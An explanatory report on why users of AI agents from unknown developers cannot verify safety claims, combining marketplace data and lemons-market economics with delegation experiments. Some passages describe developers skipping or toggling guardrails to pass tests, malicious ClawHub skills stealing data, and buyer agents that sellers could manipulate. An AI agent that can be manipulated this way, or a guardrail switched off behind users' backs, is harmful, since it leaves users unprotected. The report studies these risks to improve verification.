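# Trust and verification in open markets of AI agents from many independent developers

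## What can a user of an unknown developer's AI agent not see?

An AI agent is a language model given instructions and tools so that it can act for a user as well as answer questions. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can rebook a flight as well as explain how to do it. An agent's developer is the person or firm that builds and publishes it. Some developers are large companies, and others are small firms or individuals, who usually build on someone else's model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) expect the number of small developers to keep growing because AI-assisted programming makes agents easier to build, and expect some of the newcomers to be malicious.

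Suppose a user of Telegram, a messaging app, finds an assistant for financial news made by a developer she has never heard of. She asks about a company's quarterly results and gets a short summary. The developer promises on the assistant's profile that every answer passes a check by Loki, an open-source program that picks out the factual claims in a text and checks them by web search. This assistant is hypothetical, but Jin and colleagues put a working agent on Telegram and, in a separate experiment, ran Loki over an agent's answers.

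### The parts of an agent

The model produces the text and picks the next step. The developer writes the instructions, called the system prompt, which set out the agent's role and limits. Users normally don't see them. Tools connect the model to search engines, mailboxes, files or payment services. Many agents also have a guardrail, a separate program that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Loki is the guardrail in the financial-news assistant.

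A user sees only the messages an agent sends, not the components that produce them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of a contract-review agent that asks another agent from a public registry to summarize the indemnification clauses. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. It returns a clean but incorrect summary. No error message appears, and nothing in the exchange shows which model did the work.

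Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A system prompt may be most of what a small developer owns, and publishing it would let competitors copy it. Jin and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit.

A developer who rents a model over the internet cannot examine it either, and the company that provides it may update it at any time. The developer may also switch to a cheaper model. Either change can alter the agent's behaviour while its listing stays the same, which is known as drift. A month of good answers is therefore weak evidence that today's answers are good.

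### Hosted agents and extensions

The Telegram assistant is a hosted agent, which runs on its developer's servers and shows users only its messages and actions. An agent extension, or skill, is by contrast an add-on that users install in their own agents to give them new instructions or abilities. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers skills that install with a single command and work in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and many other agents.

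A user can read an extension's files before she installs it, or ask a more expert friend to, and she can run it in a confined space away from her passwords. Outsiders can also inspect and test it on users' behalf. OpenClaw, the project behind an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, keeps a public archive of every version of every skill on ClawHub, its marketplace, so anyone can compare this week's version with last week's. Visible code can still be malicious. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, which Koi could do because it was able to examine the skills' files.

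An examiner cannot inspect a hosted agent's files or earlier versions. A user can limit what she shares with the agent, for instance by refusing it access to her brokerage account, but she has no control over what the developer's server does with what she has already typed.

Many products run partly on the user's computer and partly on the developer's server. ClawHub's *RADAAR* listing, for example, describes a plugin for managing social media accounts, which a user installs like any other extension. Its 94 tools all forward their requests to RADAAR's server. A careful reader of the plugin's code would learn what data leaves her computer and where it goes, but not what happens to it afterward.

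### Where people find agents

An agent marketplace is any store, registry or directory where independent developers list agents or extensions. The most familiar kind resembles a phone's app store and is part of a popular chat product, like the GPT Store that OpenAI opened in January 2024.

Extension registries have looser publishing rules. When Koi ran its audit in early 2026, a developer needed only a GitHub account at least one week old to publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News. If a promotional listing on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, is right, ClawHub held more than 52,700 tools and had served 12 million downloads by May 2026.

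Other directories have developed around two technical standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and pass on work. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes MCP as covering what an agent can do and A2A as covering which agent handles a given task. Neither standard's listings cover whether the agent deserves trust. Mittal examined the listings and found instructions for calling a tool or agent, but no field for how often it succeeds, where its accuracy drops, what evidence supports the description or when that evidence expires.

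Model Context Protocol (2025), the project that maintains the first of these standards, launched an official MCP Registry in September 2025 as an open catalogue on which others can build their own. The project's documentation, *The MCP Registry*, describes a catalogue that stores metadata about servers and uses the internet's domain-name system to check who may publish under a given name. This check helps against impostors, but not against developers who publish bad servers under their real names.

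Estimates of this market's size vary by source. The news site gentic.news put the official registry at 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026), a small project's own census, counted 22,561 eleven days later by pooling the major registries and removing duplicates. It also found that around 36% of the servers had no category or only a loose one, so a user may struggle to learn even what a server is for.

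Messaging platforms are a more limited kind of marketplace. A Telegram bot is an account operated by a program, and people find it through a link, a group chat or a search. People who find the financial-news assistant see a profile that its developer wrote.

Blockchain registries are meant to work without a store owner. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard with three public registries, one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients and one for independent checks of the agents' work. They meant it to serve tasks from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that developers had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one working address,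 roughly 12,000 agents in all. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions accounted for nearly half the registrations. A listing costs little, so the number of listings in any marketplace is a poor guide to how many agents a person could actually use.

### Why use does not reveal safety

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. A search attribute is one she can judge before buying, such as the assistant's price or the languages it handles. An experience attribute is one she can judge only through use. After a week, for example, she knows whether the summaries are readable and quick. A credence attribute is one she cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because a driver whose car works again still cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing.

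Safety is mostly a credence attribute, meaning one that users can't judge even after using the product. A user who receives a correct summary can't tell whether Loki checked it or the draft was already right and nobody checked it. A false summary doesn't prove that the developer skipped the check, either. Loki failed to flag about a fifth of the non-factual answers in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so errors will reach users even when the developer runs the checker exactly as promised.

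Response time is a slightly better clue. In that experiment, Loki took about 16 seconds per answer on average on an ordinary server, while the agent took about 2 seconds to write one. A reply that arrives after three seconds should therefore make the user wonder whether Loki ran, although a dishonest developer can add a delay to hide that it didn't.

A user can check some aspects of safety, for example by asking the agent to do something plainly harmful and seeing whether it refuses. But this tests only one request on one day, and the failures people worry about most are rare, delayed, or out of sight. For example, a user would see nothing different on their screen if the developer sold a copy of the conversation.

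### What developers claim, and how the claims go wrong

A safety claim is a developer's statement about an agent's safeguards, tests, data handling or behaviour. Most claims are about which model runs, which guardrail runs, what tests the agent has passed or what happens to the user's data. Each kind needs different evidence.

Claims about the model and the guardrail cover every answer, so a past check doesn't show whether they hold today. A developer can also apply the guardrail to some replies and skip it for others. Claims about tests concern a past event, so in principle someone else could repeat the test, but the agent that passed in March may have a different model and prompt by June. Claims about data are probably the hardest to support, because they assert that something never happens, for example that nobody copies the data, now or in the future. Proving the other claims also doesn't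 prove the claims about data. Jin and colleagues devised a way to prove that a guardrail ran, but the developer can still read the conversation.

False claims can also come from either malice or negligence, which look the same to the user. A malicious developer of the financial-news assistant might never have installed Loki, and the timings above suggest a motive, since an honest check makes users wait several times as long. A negligent developer may have installed Loki but broken the connection in an update without noticing, or set it up to check only part of each answer. Jin and colleagues design for both cases, and treat a guardrail that someone has skipped, misconfigured or altered as the same problem for the user.

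A developer can also be honestly overconfident. The developer may run Loki on every answer, believe that this makes the assistant reliable, and advertise it as reliable. This belief is sincere but wrong, because the checker misses some errors. Mittal uses the term "confident-wrong" for a related failure, in which an agent returns a fluent, well-formed but incorrect result with no sign of doubt. Mittal regards such answers as faithful reports of mistaken beliefs rather than attacks. The paper is an argument and includes no measurements, so it leaves open how common the failure is. The threat of a fine may deter a developer from lying, but a developer who believes the claim sees no reason to fear a fine and is more likely to learn the truth from an outside test.

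### What the best-known developers disclose

The best evidence on how much developers voluntarily publish concerns the prominent ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that met its tests for autonomy and influence. An agent counted as influential if it drew heavy public interest, or if its developer was worth at least a billion dollars or had a recognised place in frontier AI. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, as of 31 December 2025, and then gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections.

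Four of the 30 agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study later in the same paper gives the number as two.) Twenty-five disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing. HubSpot, which makes business software, reports that the firm PacketLabs did penetration testing on its agents, but gives neither the method nor the results.

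The gap between documents about models and documents about agents matters a good deal for small developers. Almost all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the companies behind those models publish safety reports. As Staufer and colleagues observe, however, an agent's risky behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies. If a developer who rents one of these models cites its safety report, users still learn nothing from it about the parts that the developer added.

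These figures measure what companies publish. The researchers ran no tests, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing the results. Their criteria also excluded most small developers, and they warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns. The index therefore doesn't show whether lone developers disclose less than billion-dollar companies do. They might disclose more, since a hobbyist with no trade secrets can publish the whole agent.

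### Six grounds for trust

If a user cannot look inside an agent, she needs some other reason to rely on it. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared the designs of several agent protocols and sorted the possible reasons into six, none of which they consider sufficient alone. They were writing about agents that must decide whether to trust other agents, but their categories fit a human user just as well:

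- A *brief* is a credential that others can verify, such as a signed statement from an auditor who has examined the financial-news assistant.
- A *claim* is the developer's own description of the agent, like the line about Loki in the profile.
- *Proof* is cryptographic evidence of what actually ran, for instance a signed record from isolated hardware showing that Loki processed this particular answer.
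- *Stake* is money or other collateral that the developer puts up and loses if misbehaviour comes to light.
- *Reputation* is the accumulated feedback of earlier users.
- *Constraint* means technical limits on what the agent can do, so that even a bad one causes little damage.

Existing protocols draw on these very unevenly. According to Hu and Rong, A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, which suits companies that already know each other. ERC-8004 was designed to support reputation, proof and stake as well. But its proof and stake depend on the registry for independent checks, and Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of that registry on any of the three blockchains by May 2026.

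## Why do honest developers lose when safety claims cost nothing?

Nearly every listing includes a claim by the developer, which costs nothing to make. A developer who never installed a fact-checker can publish the same claim as one who pays to run it on every answer. Economists have studied this kind of market since 1970, starting with used cars, and their models explain why honest sellers tend to lose and what would have to change.

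### Used cars and unknown agents

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know from driving their cars whether they are good or bad ("lemons"), but buyers can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on sale. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, so she may keep it. As good cars leave the market, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars withdraw next.

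In Akerlof's numerical example, this process continues until no car sells at any price. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Cutting the price doesn't help, because it drives out the best of the remaining cars. At any price p up to 2, the average car on offer is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is always less than p.

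Agents fit this pattern even when they are free, because developers still compete for users. A developer who runs the fact-checker pays for the computing and makes users wait. If users can't tell which developers run one, her effort raises their opinion of financial-news assistants in general but does little for their opinion of hers. Akerlof made the same point about sellers whom buyers judge by a group average. He also argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

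Good sellers can be driven out of a market even when bad sellers are rare. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) describes a market in which each seller receives a private signal of their item's quality, which is bad with a small probability t. In one equilibrium, buyers assume that anyone willing to sell has had a bad signal, so sellers with good signals stay out and the assumption comes true. The gains from trade then shrink with the square of t. This is only one possible outcome, but it means a marketplace can't dismiss the problem just because most of its developers are decent.

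Guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences developed partly to deal with hidden quality, and Akerlof did not conclude that markets where quality is hidden must fail. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying from the company, but a lone developer publishing a first agent has no brand to lose.

### Talk, signals and screening

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when it is as easy to make whether it is true or false. Such claims can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) imagines an employer choosing between a demanding job and an easy one for a worker who knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from what she says. When the two sides' interests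 only partly align, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that the speaker reveals only a rough category, and that talk can convey more as their interests come closer. A developer has little reason to lie about whether an assistant covers Japanese companies, because users who need them would soon leave. But every developer wants users to believe that its assistant's answers are fact-checked, whether or not they are, so users can't rely on that claim alone.

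A signal is a costly act that costs better sellers less than worse ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, only the more productive workers study, as long as y* is between 1 and 2. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, and it works as a signal only because it costs less productive workers more.

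For an agent, the signal might be a test result that others can reproduce. Mittal proposes listings that would give, for example, a reliability of 0.91 on a named benchmark, a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the version tested and an expiry date thirty days away. Anyone can make up the figure of 0.91, but it is hard for a weak agent to produce evidence for it that holds up when others repeat the test.

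In screening, the side that lacks information offers a choice that leads people to sort themselves. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) considers insurers who can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. If they offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate, high-risk customers take the full cover and low-risk customers settle for partial. This sorting makes low-risk customers worse off without benefiting high-risk ones. In some markets, no stable set of contracts exists. An agent marketplace could offer a plain listing and a prominent one that comes with unannounced tests. Developers who know that their fact-checker is usually off would have a reason to choose the plain listing.

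### Mittal's model of agent listings

In Mittal's model, a provider is an agent together with its developer. High-type providers (H) complete a task correctly with probability r_H, and low-type providers (L) do so with a smaller probability r_L. Providers know their own type, but users, who may themselves be agents, know only that a share λ of providers are high-type.

The trust price, B, is what a provider earns from being trusted, whether in higher fees, more work or both. It rises with the reliability that users expect. Write B_H for the trust price of a provider that users believe to be high, and B_L for one that they believe to be low. The gain from overclaiming is the difference:

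g = B_H − B_L

A low-reliability provider gains g by passing for a high-reliability one. In Mittal's simulation, the reliabilities are 0.92 and 0.55, and g is the difference, 0.37, as it would be if the trust price equaled the expected reliability. The examples below use the same numbers.

Mittal writes about accuracy, but the argument also works for a guardrail, so long as users favour agents that they believe have one.

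Free claims can't separate the two types. Suppose that they did, so that users trusted providers who wrote "every answer is checked" more than those who wrote "some answers are checked". Any provider with the weaker sentence could switch to the stronger one. The switch costs nothing, nobody verifies it, and it raises the trust price, so all of them would switch. The stronger sentence then comes from everybody and tells users nothing. They can only assume the average reliability:

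λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L

If half the providers are high, this is 0.735. Economists call the result a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which good and bad sellers look alike. In a separating equilibrium they behave differently, so buyers can tell them apart.

Providers then stop investing in reliability. Suppose every provider starts out low and can pay κ to become high, perhaps by renting a better model. A provider receives 0.735 − κ if it pays and 0.735 if it doesn't, because a single provider among thousands doesn't change the average. So nobody pays, the share of high providers falls to zero, and average reliability falls to 0.55. Providers don't make even an improvement that costs 0.10 and would be worth 0.37 to users.

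Good providers can also leave the market. One who could earn 0.80 elsewhere won't stay for 0.735. If there are only two types of provider, the good ones leave in a single step, but with many grades of quality, each departure lowers the average quality and may trigger the next, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

The collapse is complete because developers in the model gain from reliability only through what users believe. Real developers have other motives, such as pride or their own use of the agent, which may keep some of them honest even though the market doesn't pay them for it. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

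### A test that bad providers would rather skip

If we add a test, a high provider pays c_H to pass it and a low provider pays c_H + c, where c is the extra cost of faking. Users then believe that providers who pass are high and that all others are low.

A high provider who takes the test ends up with B_H − c_H, and one who skips it gets B_L. The test is worth taking if B_H − c_H ≥ B_L, which is the same as c_H ≤ g. A low provider who fakes a pass ends up with B_H − c_H − c, against B_L for staying honest. Faking doesn't pay if B_L ≥ B_H − c_H − c, or g ≤ c_H + c. Both conditions must hold for the types to separate:

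c_H ≤ g ≤ c_H + c

The gain from being trusted must be at least as large as the test's cost to an honest provider, but smaller than its cost to a cheat. Spence's range for education has the same form.

Mittal's main text gives a shorter condition, c > g, and adds in words that the test must stay cheap enough for honest providers. The proof in appendix A.4 has the exact version, c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H. This agrees with the condition above except at the boundary, where a low provider is indifferent. The short condition is exact only if the test costs an honest provider nothing. Otherwise it can mislead in both directions, as these cases with g = 0.37 show:

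| c_H | c | c_H + c | High provider takes the test? | Low provider fakes it? | Do the types separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes | No | Yes, although c is below g |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | No | No | No, although c is above g |

The last row is probably the main worry for small developers. Much of a test's cost is fixed, while the gain from being trusted grows with the number of users. Suppose an outside test costs $5,000 and users' trust would earn a hobbyist an extra $3,000. The hobbyist won't take the test, however hard it is to fake, so users will still see only a bare claim. A developer who also has to improve the agent needs an even larger gain, because g must then cover both κ and c_H.

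A test can also leave honest providers worse off than no test. Spence found this for education. If half the workers are productive and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, productive workers earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 of it on education. In Mittal's market, a test with c_H = 0.25 leaves a high provider with 0.67, less than the 0.735 that every provider receives when users trust them all equally. However, this comparison overstates how well providers do without a test, because the average would gradually fall to 0.55 as investment stopped.

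Even with a test available, several equilibria are possible, including one in which nobody takes it. With the same numbers (c_H = 0.25 and half the providers high), a high provider has no reason to take the test first, because it would get 0.67 instead of 0.735. Mittal's argument that this equilibrium is fragile therefore fails in this case. It assumes that a high provider would gain by taking the test, since users would realise that only a high provider benefits from doing so. A marketplace may have to require an expensive test before anyone takes it.

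### What the simulation adds

Mittal also simulated the market. Each provider has its own cost of becoming reliable. In each round, it chooses whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise, based on what would pay best at that moment. Half the providers start out reliable. The results are averages over 24 runs with different random seeds.

When claims were free, the reliability that users received fell to 0.55 within a few rounds, and almost no providers kept investing. With a test that cost 1.5 times g to fake, reliability stayed near 0.92 and about 58% of providers invested, against a predicted 58.3%. The rest, for whom becoming reliable would have cost more than it brought in, no longer gained from pretending. When Mittal varied the faking cost c, the share of providers who overclaimed dropped from a majority to almost none as c rose above g. According to the appendix, the switch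 happens exactly at c = g only if honest providers take the test for free.

These figures illustrate the assumptions and don't measure a real market. No language model answered a question in the simulation. Mittal chose the two reliabilities, assumed a perfect judge of correctness, and gives the magnitudes no empirical weight. The match between 58% and 58.3% shows that the program follows the equations. How much real developers gain by overclaiming, or what it would cost them to fake a particular test, is still unknown.

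### Errors along a chain of agents

Agents also hire other agents, which makes their developers buyers in the same kind of market. The financial-news assistant might ask one agent to find the quarterly report, and that agent might pass the tables to another. If each of the three agents is right 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the chain is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61).

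Longer chains do much worse. Five agents in a row, each with a reliability of 0.55, produce a correct answer about 5% of the time. If checks between the steps catch half the errors at each step, they raise an agent's effective reliability from 0.92 to 0.96, and a chain of five is right about 82% of the time.

Chains of agents also weaken the reward for improving an agent. A developer who raises a stand-alone agent's accuracy from 55% to 92% gives its users 37 more correct answers in every hundred. If the agent depends on two others that stay at 55%, the same improvement raises the chain's success rate only from about 17% to 28%. A user who judges by the final answer therefore sees less than a third of the improvement.

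Assuming independence is a simplification, as Mittal says, because agents built on similar models often fail on the same inputs. Shared errors can help a chain, which would be right 85% of the time if all three agents failed on exactly the same questions. But they harm checking, because a second agent that fails on the same inputs will approve the first one's mistake.

### Why silence doesn't expose the bad sellers

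A classic reply is that good sellers will prove their quality and buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* traces this "unraveling" argument to papers by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom from 1978 to 1981. Lecture notes from MIT describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

Imagine five developers who run a fact-checker on 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their answers. If none of them publishes proof of its rate, users assume the average, 50%. The developers at 100% and 75% therefore do better by publishing. Users then expect 25% from the remaining three, so the developer at 50% publishes too. The last two average 12.5%, so the developer at 25% also publishes, and only the developer who never runs the checker has nothing to gain by doing so.

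This argument works only if the developers have proof to publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that the disclosure models allow a seller to withhold information but not to lie. If the developer who never runs the checker could also write "100%", users would have no reason to believe the number from anyone. A line on a Telegram profile is unverified in this way, so the argument doesn't make it credible. The argument does suggest that developers might adopt proof that is reliable and easy to produce without being forced to.

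Disclosure is often incomplete even where sellers do have proof. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, makes this failure to unravel one of its main questions. In 2011, for example, Maricopa County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants could choose whether to display. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a grade posted online. Disclosure generally fell as results got worse, but the better restaurants with an A grade disclosed less often than the weaker ones with an A, so a diner who assumed the worst of every silent restaurant would have avoided some of the cleanest. The researchers think the better ones stayed silent partly to signal confidence.

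Hotz and Xiao show that sellers may also hide their quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers switch more readily, which forces sellers to compete harder on price. Asseyer and Weksler point out that unravelling assumes all sellers know their own quality, and this may be the most relevant problem for agents. A developer may not know that an update broke their fact-checker, and one who has never tested an agent has no result to hide. Users can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding poor quality or doesn't know the agent's quality.

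Voluntary disclosure hasn't become the norm among larger developers either. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for most of the prominent agents in their index. When missing results are this common, buyers can infer little from them about any one agent.

### What the model takes for granted

Mittal's remedy requires tasks that have checkable answers and that cost a good agent less to complete successfully than a bad one, such as summarizing a contract whose correct summary is known. But no task reveals whether a developer keeps a copy of the conversation, so a dishonest developer can falsely claim not to at almost no extra cost. Mittal accepts that agent protocols may be unable to solve the lemons problem where capabilities can't be checked.

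A developer can also switch a guardrail on for the test and off afterwards. In the model, a provider's type is fixed once it has invested, but a developer who can change type this easily pays little more to pass than an honest one does. Mittal's design makes evidence expire after a set time and whenever the version changes, but somebody still has to notice when a hosted agent changes.

The model also assumes that providers know their own type, which fits badly with the paper's main concern about agents that are sincerely wrong about themselves. The cost of faking a test doesn't deter a developer who doesn't intend to fake it, although the agent can still fail the test.

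Developers' identities also have to last if the fear of losing business is to deter lying. In Mittal's model, that fear adds an amount on the order of δ/(1 − δ) × p × g to the cost of lying, where δ is the weight a developer gives to the next period's income relative to this period's, p is the chance in each period that someone catches the lie, and g is the gain from overclaiming. With δ at 0.9, the fear outweighs the gain only if p is above about 11%. For a quality that users can't judge even after use, p may be far lower. And a developer who can easily return under a new name, as on ClawHub at the time of Koi's audit, loses almost nothing when caught.

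Finally, users must draw sensible conclusions from what they see and act on them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tests how people respond to disclosure in a simulated lemons market. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market of AI buyers and sellers, the buying agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, and sellers could manipulate them. Most models also did worse with more options. When the search limit rose from 3 results to 100, the welfare score for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, fell from 1,800 to 600. Newer models may choose better. But if buyers take whichever offer arrives first, a developer whose fact-checker slows every reply could lose the sale even after passing the test.

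## How do people choose among agents they cannot inspect?

Evidence of safety helps an honest developer only if it changes what users choose. Most research on this uses simulated AI systems, so it shows more about how people respond to a type of information than about how they behave in an actual store. Some of it concerns choices made by AI agents, which increasingly pick tools and other agents for users.

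### An experimental market with good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI* reports an experiment in which 330 paid participants, recruited online, made decisions in a small lemons market. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten pence, whether the participant or the AI gave it. Participants learned immediately whether the answer was right.

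The ten AI systems were simulated, and three, six or nine of them were bad, depending on the group. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The number of bad systems stayed the same throughout, but the researchers replaced the individual systems after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and stick with it. They could only learn how risky the market was as a whole, much like users of a marketplace with thousands of listings.

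Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others could also look up an accuracy score, which was either about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the higher score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which represented systems that do well on a benchmark and badly in use. The last group also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which exposed the bad systems with high scores. This full-information group had 30 people, who all chose from a pool with nine bad systems. The other six combinations of pool and information had 50 people each.

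The table shows the three pools. The delegation figures combine people who saw an accuracy score with people who saw only names, because the two groups delegated at similar rates.

| Bad systems in the pool | Bad systems with a high score | How often a random pick is right | Decisions delegated | Extra coins per ten decisions with an accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1 | 67.5% | 60% | 36 |
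| 6 of 10 | 2 | 45% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 | 22.5% | 33% | 8 (could be chance) |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Someone who saw only the systems' names should therefore have delegated when three systems were bad, but not when six or nine were. People did delegate less as the pool got worse, but they adjusted far too little. They delegated too rarely in the best pool and still delegated about a third of their decisions in the worst.

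People who saw only names also learned slowly. Over the 30 rounds, they came to delegate slightly more in the best pool and slightly less in the worst, but they soon stopped improving. When the researchers asked how many of the ten systems were bad, people guessed too high in the best pool and too low in the other two, and their guesses barely improved. Biermann and colleagues, cited in the paper, likewise found that people struggle to judge an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and that explanations can make this worse.

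### What an accuracy score is worth

A flawed score can still be useful. In the pool of four good and six bad systems, all four good ones have a high score, but so do two of the bad ones. A participant who picks only among these six high scorers has a 2/3 chance of getting a good system.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer. Let b be the share of bad systems and m the chance that a bad system has a high score. If good systems always score high, then

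Pr(good | high score) = (1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b × m)

With b = 0.6 and m = 1/3, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3.

A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (90% of 30), a bad one earns 4.5, and a person who is right 55% of the time earns 16.5. Delegating to a high scorer therefore brings an expected gain of

(2/3 × 27) + (1/3 × 4.5) − 16.5 = 3 coins

If she has no scores to go by, she has to pick from the whole pool, and the same sum gives

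(0.4 × 27) + (0.6 × 4.5) − 16.5 = −3 coins

A score that a third of the bad systems also earn is enough to make delegation worthwhile for the average participant, who would otherwise do better alone. Someone who is right more than 65% of the time on her own should still ignore the score.

Participants who saw scores chose better systems but didn't delegate any more often. Had they reasoned as described above, they would have delegated much more often in this pool. Among people who saw only names, the share of bad picks was close to the share of bad systems in the pool. Scores cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 60%, which would lower the share of bad picks from roughly 60% to about 37%. A person relying on the score alone can expect at least 33% of their picks to be bad.

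The score helped least in the worst pool. Three of the four high scorers there were bad, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would usually have picked a bad system. People choosing from this pool looked up more systems than people in the better pools, but gained little from it. A badge in an agent marketplace would have the same weakness, because its value depends on both how many bad agents can earn it and how many bad agents the marketplace lets in.

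### Fully informed people still held back

Participants with full information could identify the good system with certainty and almost never picked a bad one, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Delegating every decision would have earned about 810 coins on average, and it was the better choice for any participant who was right no more than 90% of the time on her own. The group earned an average of 147 coins less than it would have with full delegation.

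The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not measure any of these. People who knew the task better delegated less, and so did people who said they enjoy exploring technology. How well people said they understood AI made no clear difference. The study's design also allows another explanation, because only people facing nine bad systems received full information, and seeing so many bad systems may have put some of them off AI in general.

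Even conclusive proof may win over only some of the users who would benefit, which is discouraging for honest developers. The results are more encouraging for marketplaces, because keeping bad agents out may do as much for users as explaining every agent in full. People who saw only accuracy scores in the best pool earned about as much as fully informed people in the worst one. The researchers favour short, standardized disclosures that regulators can enforce and that appear next to the choice, where people will see them.

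These results probably make users look better at choosing than they are, because the experiment used accuracy as a proxy for quality and told people after every decision whether the answer was right. Someone using the financial-news assistant never finds out whether the fact-checker ran, so she has much less to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that safety is harder to express as a number than accuracy, and that people might underestimate risks even when a developer discloses them.

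The scores were also more dependable than anything in a typical listing. They followed a fixed rule, and participants knew how often a bad system would get a high score. Sellers couldn't change their scores, prices or anything else in response to what buyers did.

The bad systems were also unusually easy to recognise. A system that answers only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly does much worse than a coin toss, so a few delegated decisions are enough to raise suspicion. A bad agent in a real store is more likely to be right most of the time and fail in rare but important cases, which would make it harder to recognise.

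### Do people respond to labels?

Participants in that experiment had practised with the scores and passed a comprehension check. Someone who sees an unfamiliar badge in a store has had no such preparation, and research on labels has mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper about automated investment advice, reviews several studies. A 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect. A 2008 study found that labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants didn't know or understand the label. But Kim and colleagues (2016) found that assurance seals on shopping websites raised trust and eased people's concerns.

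Research from 2020, also covered in that review, suggests one way to reconcile these findings: a label raises trust in a system that people find somewhat untrustworthy, but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. If this holds for agents, an unknown developer would gain more from a certificate than a famous company would.

People's stated views on certificates may not predict their choices well. In survey data analysed by Todd and Seay (2020), about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. Survey respondents, however, do not have to pay more or wait longer for the certified option.

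A label can also raise trust without improving people's judgement. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines online for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars and then judged three scenarios. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change those judgements, but it made people expect the technology to be easier to use and raised a human-like form of trust, the belief that the AI means well. The study tested a word in a text about cars rather than a certificate, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat a badge from a known auditor.

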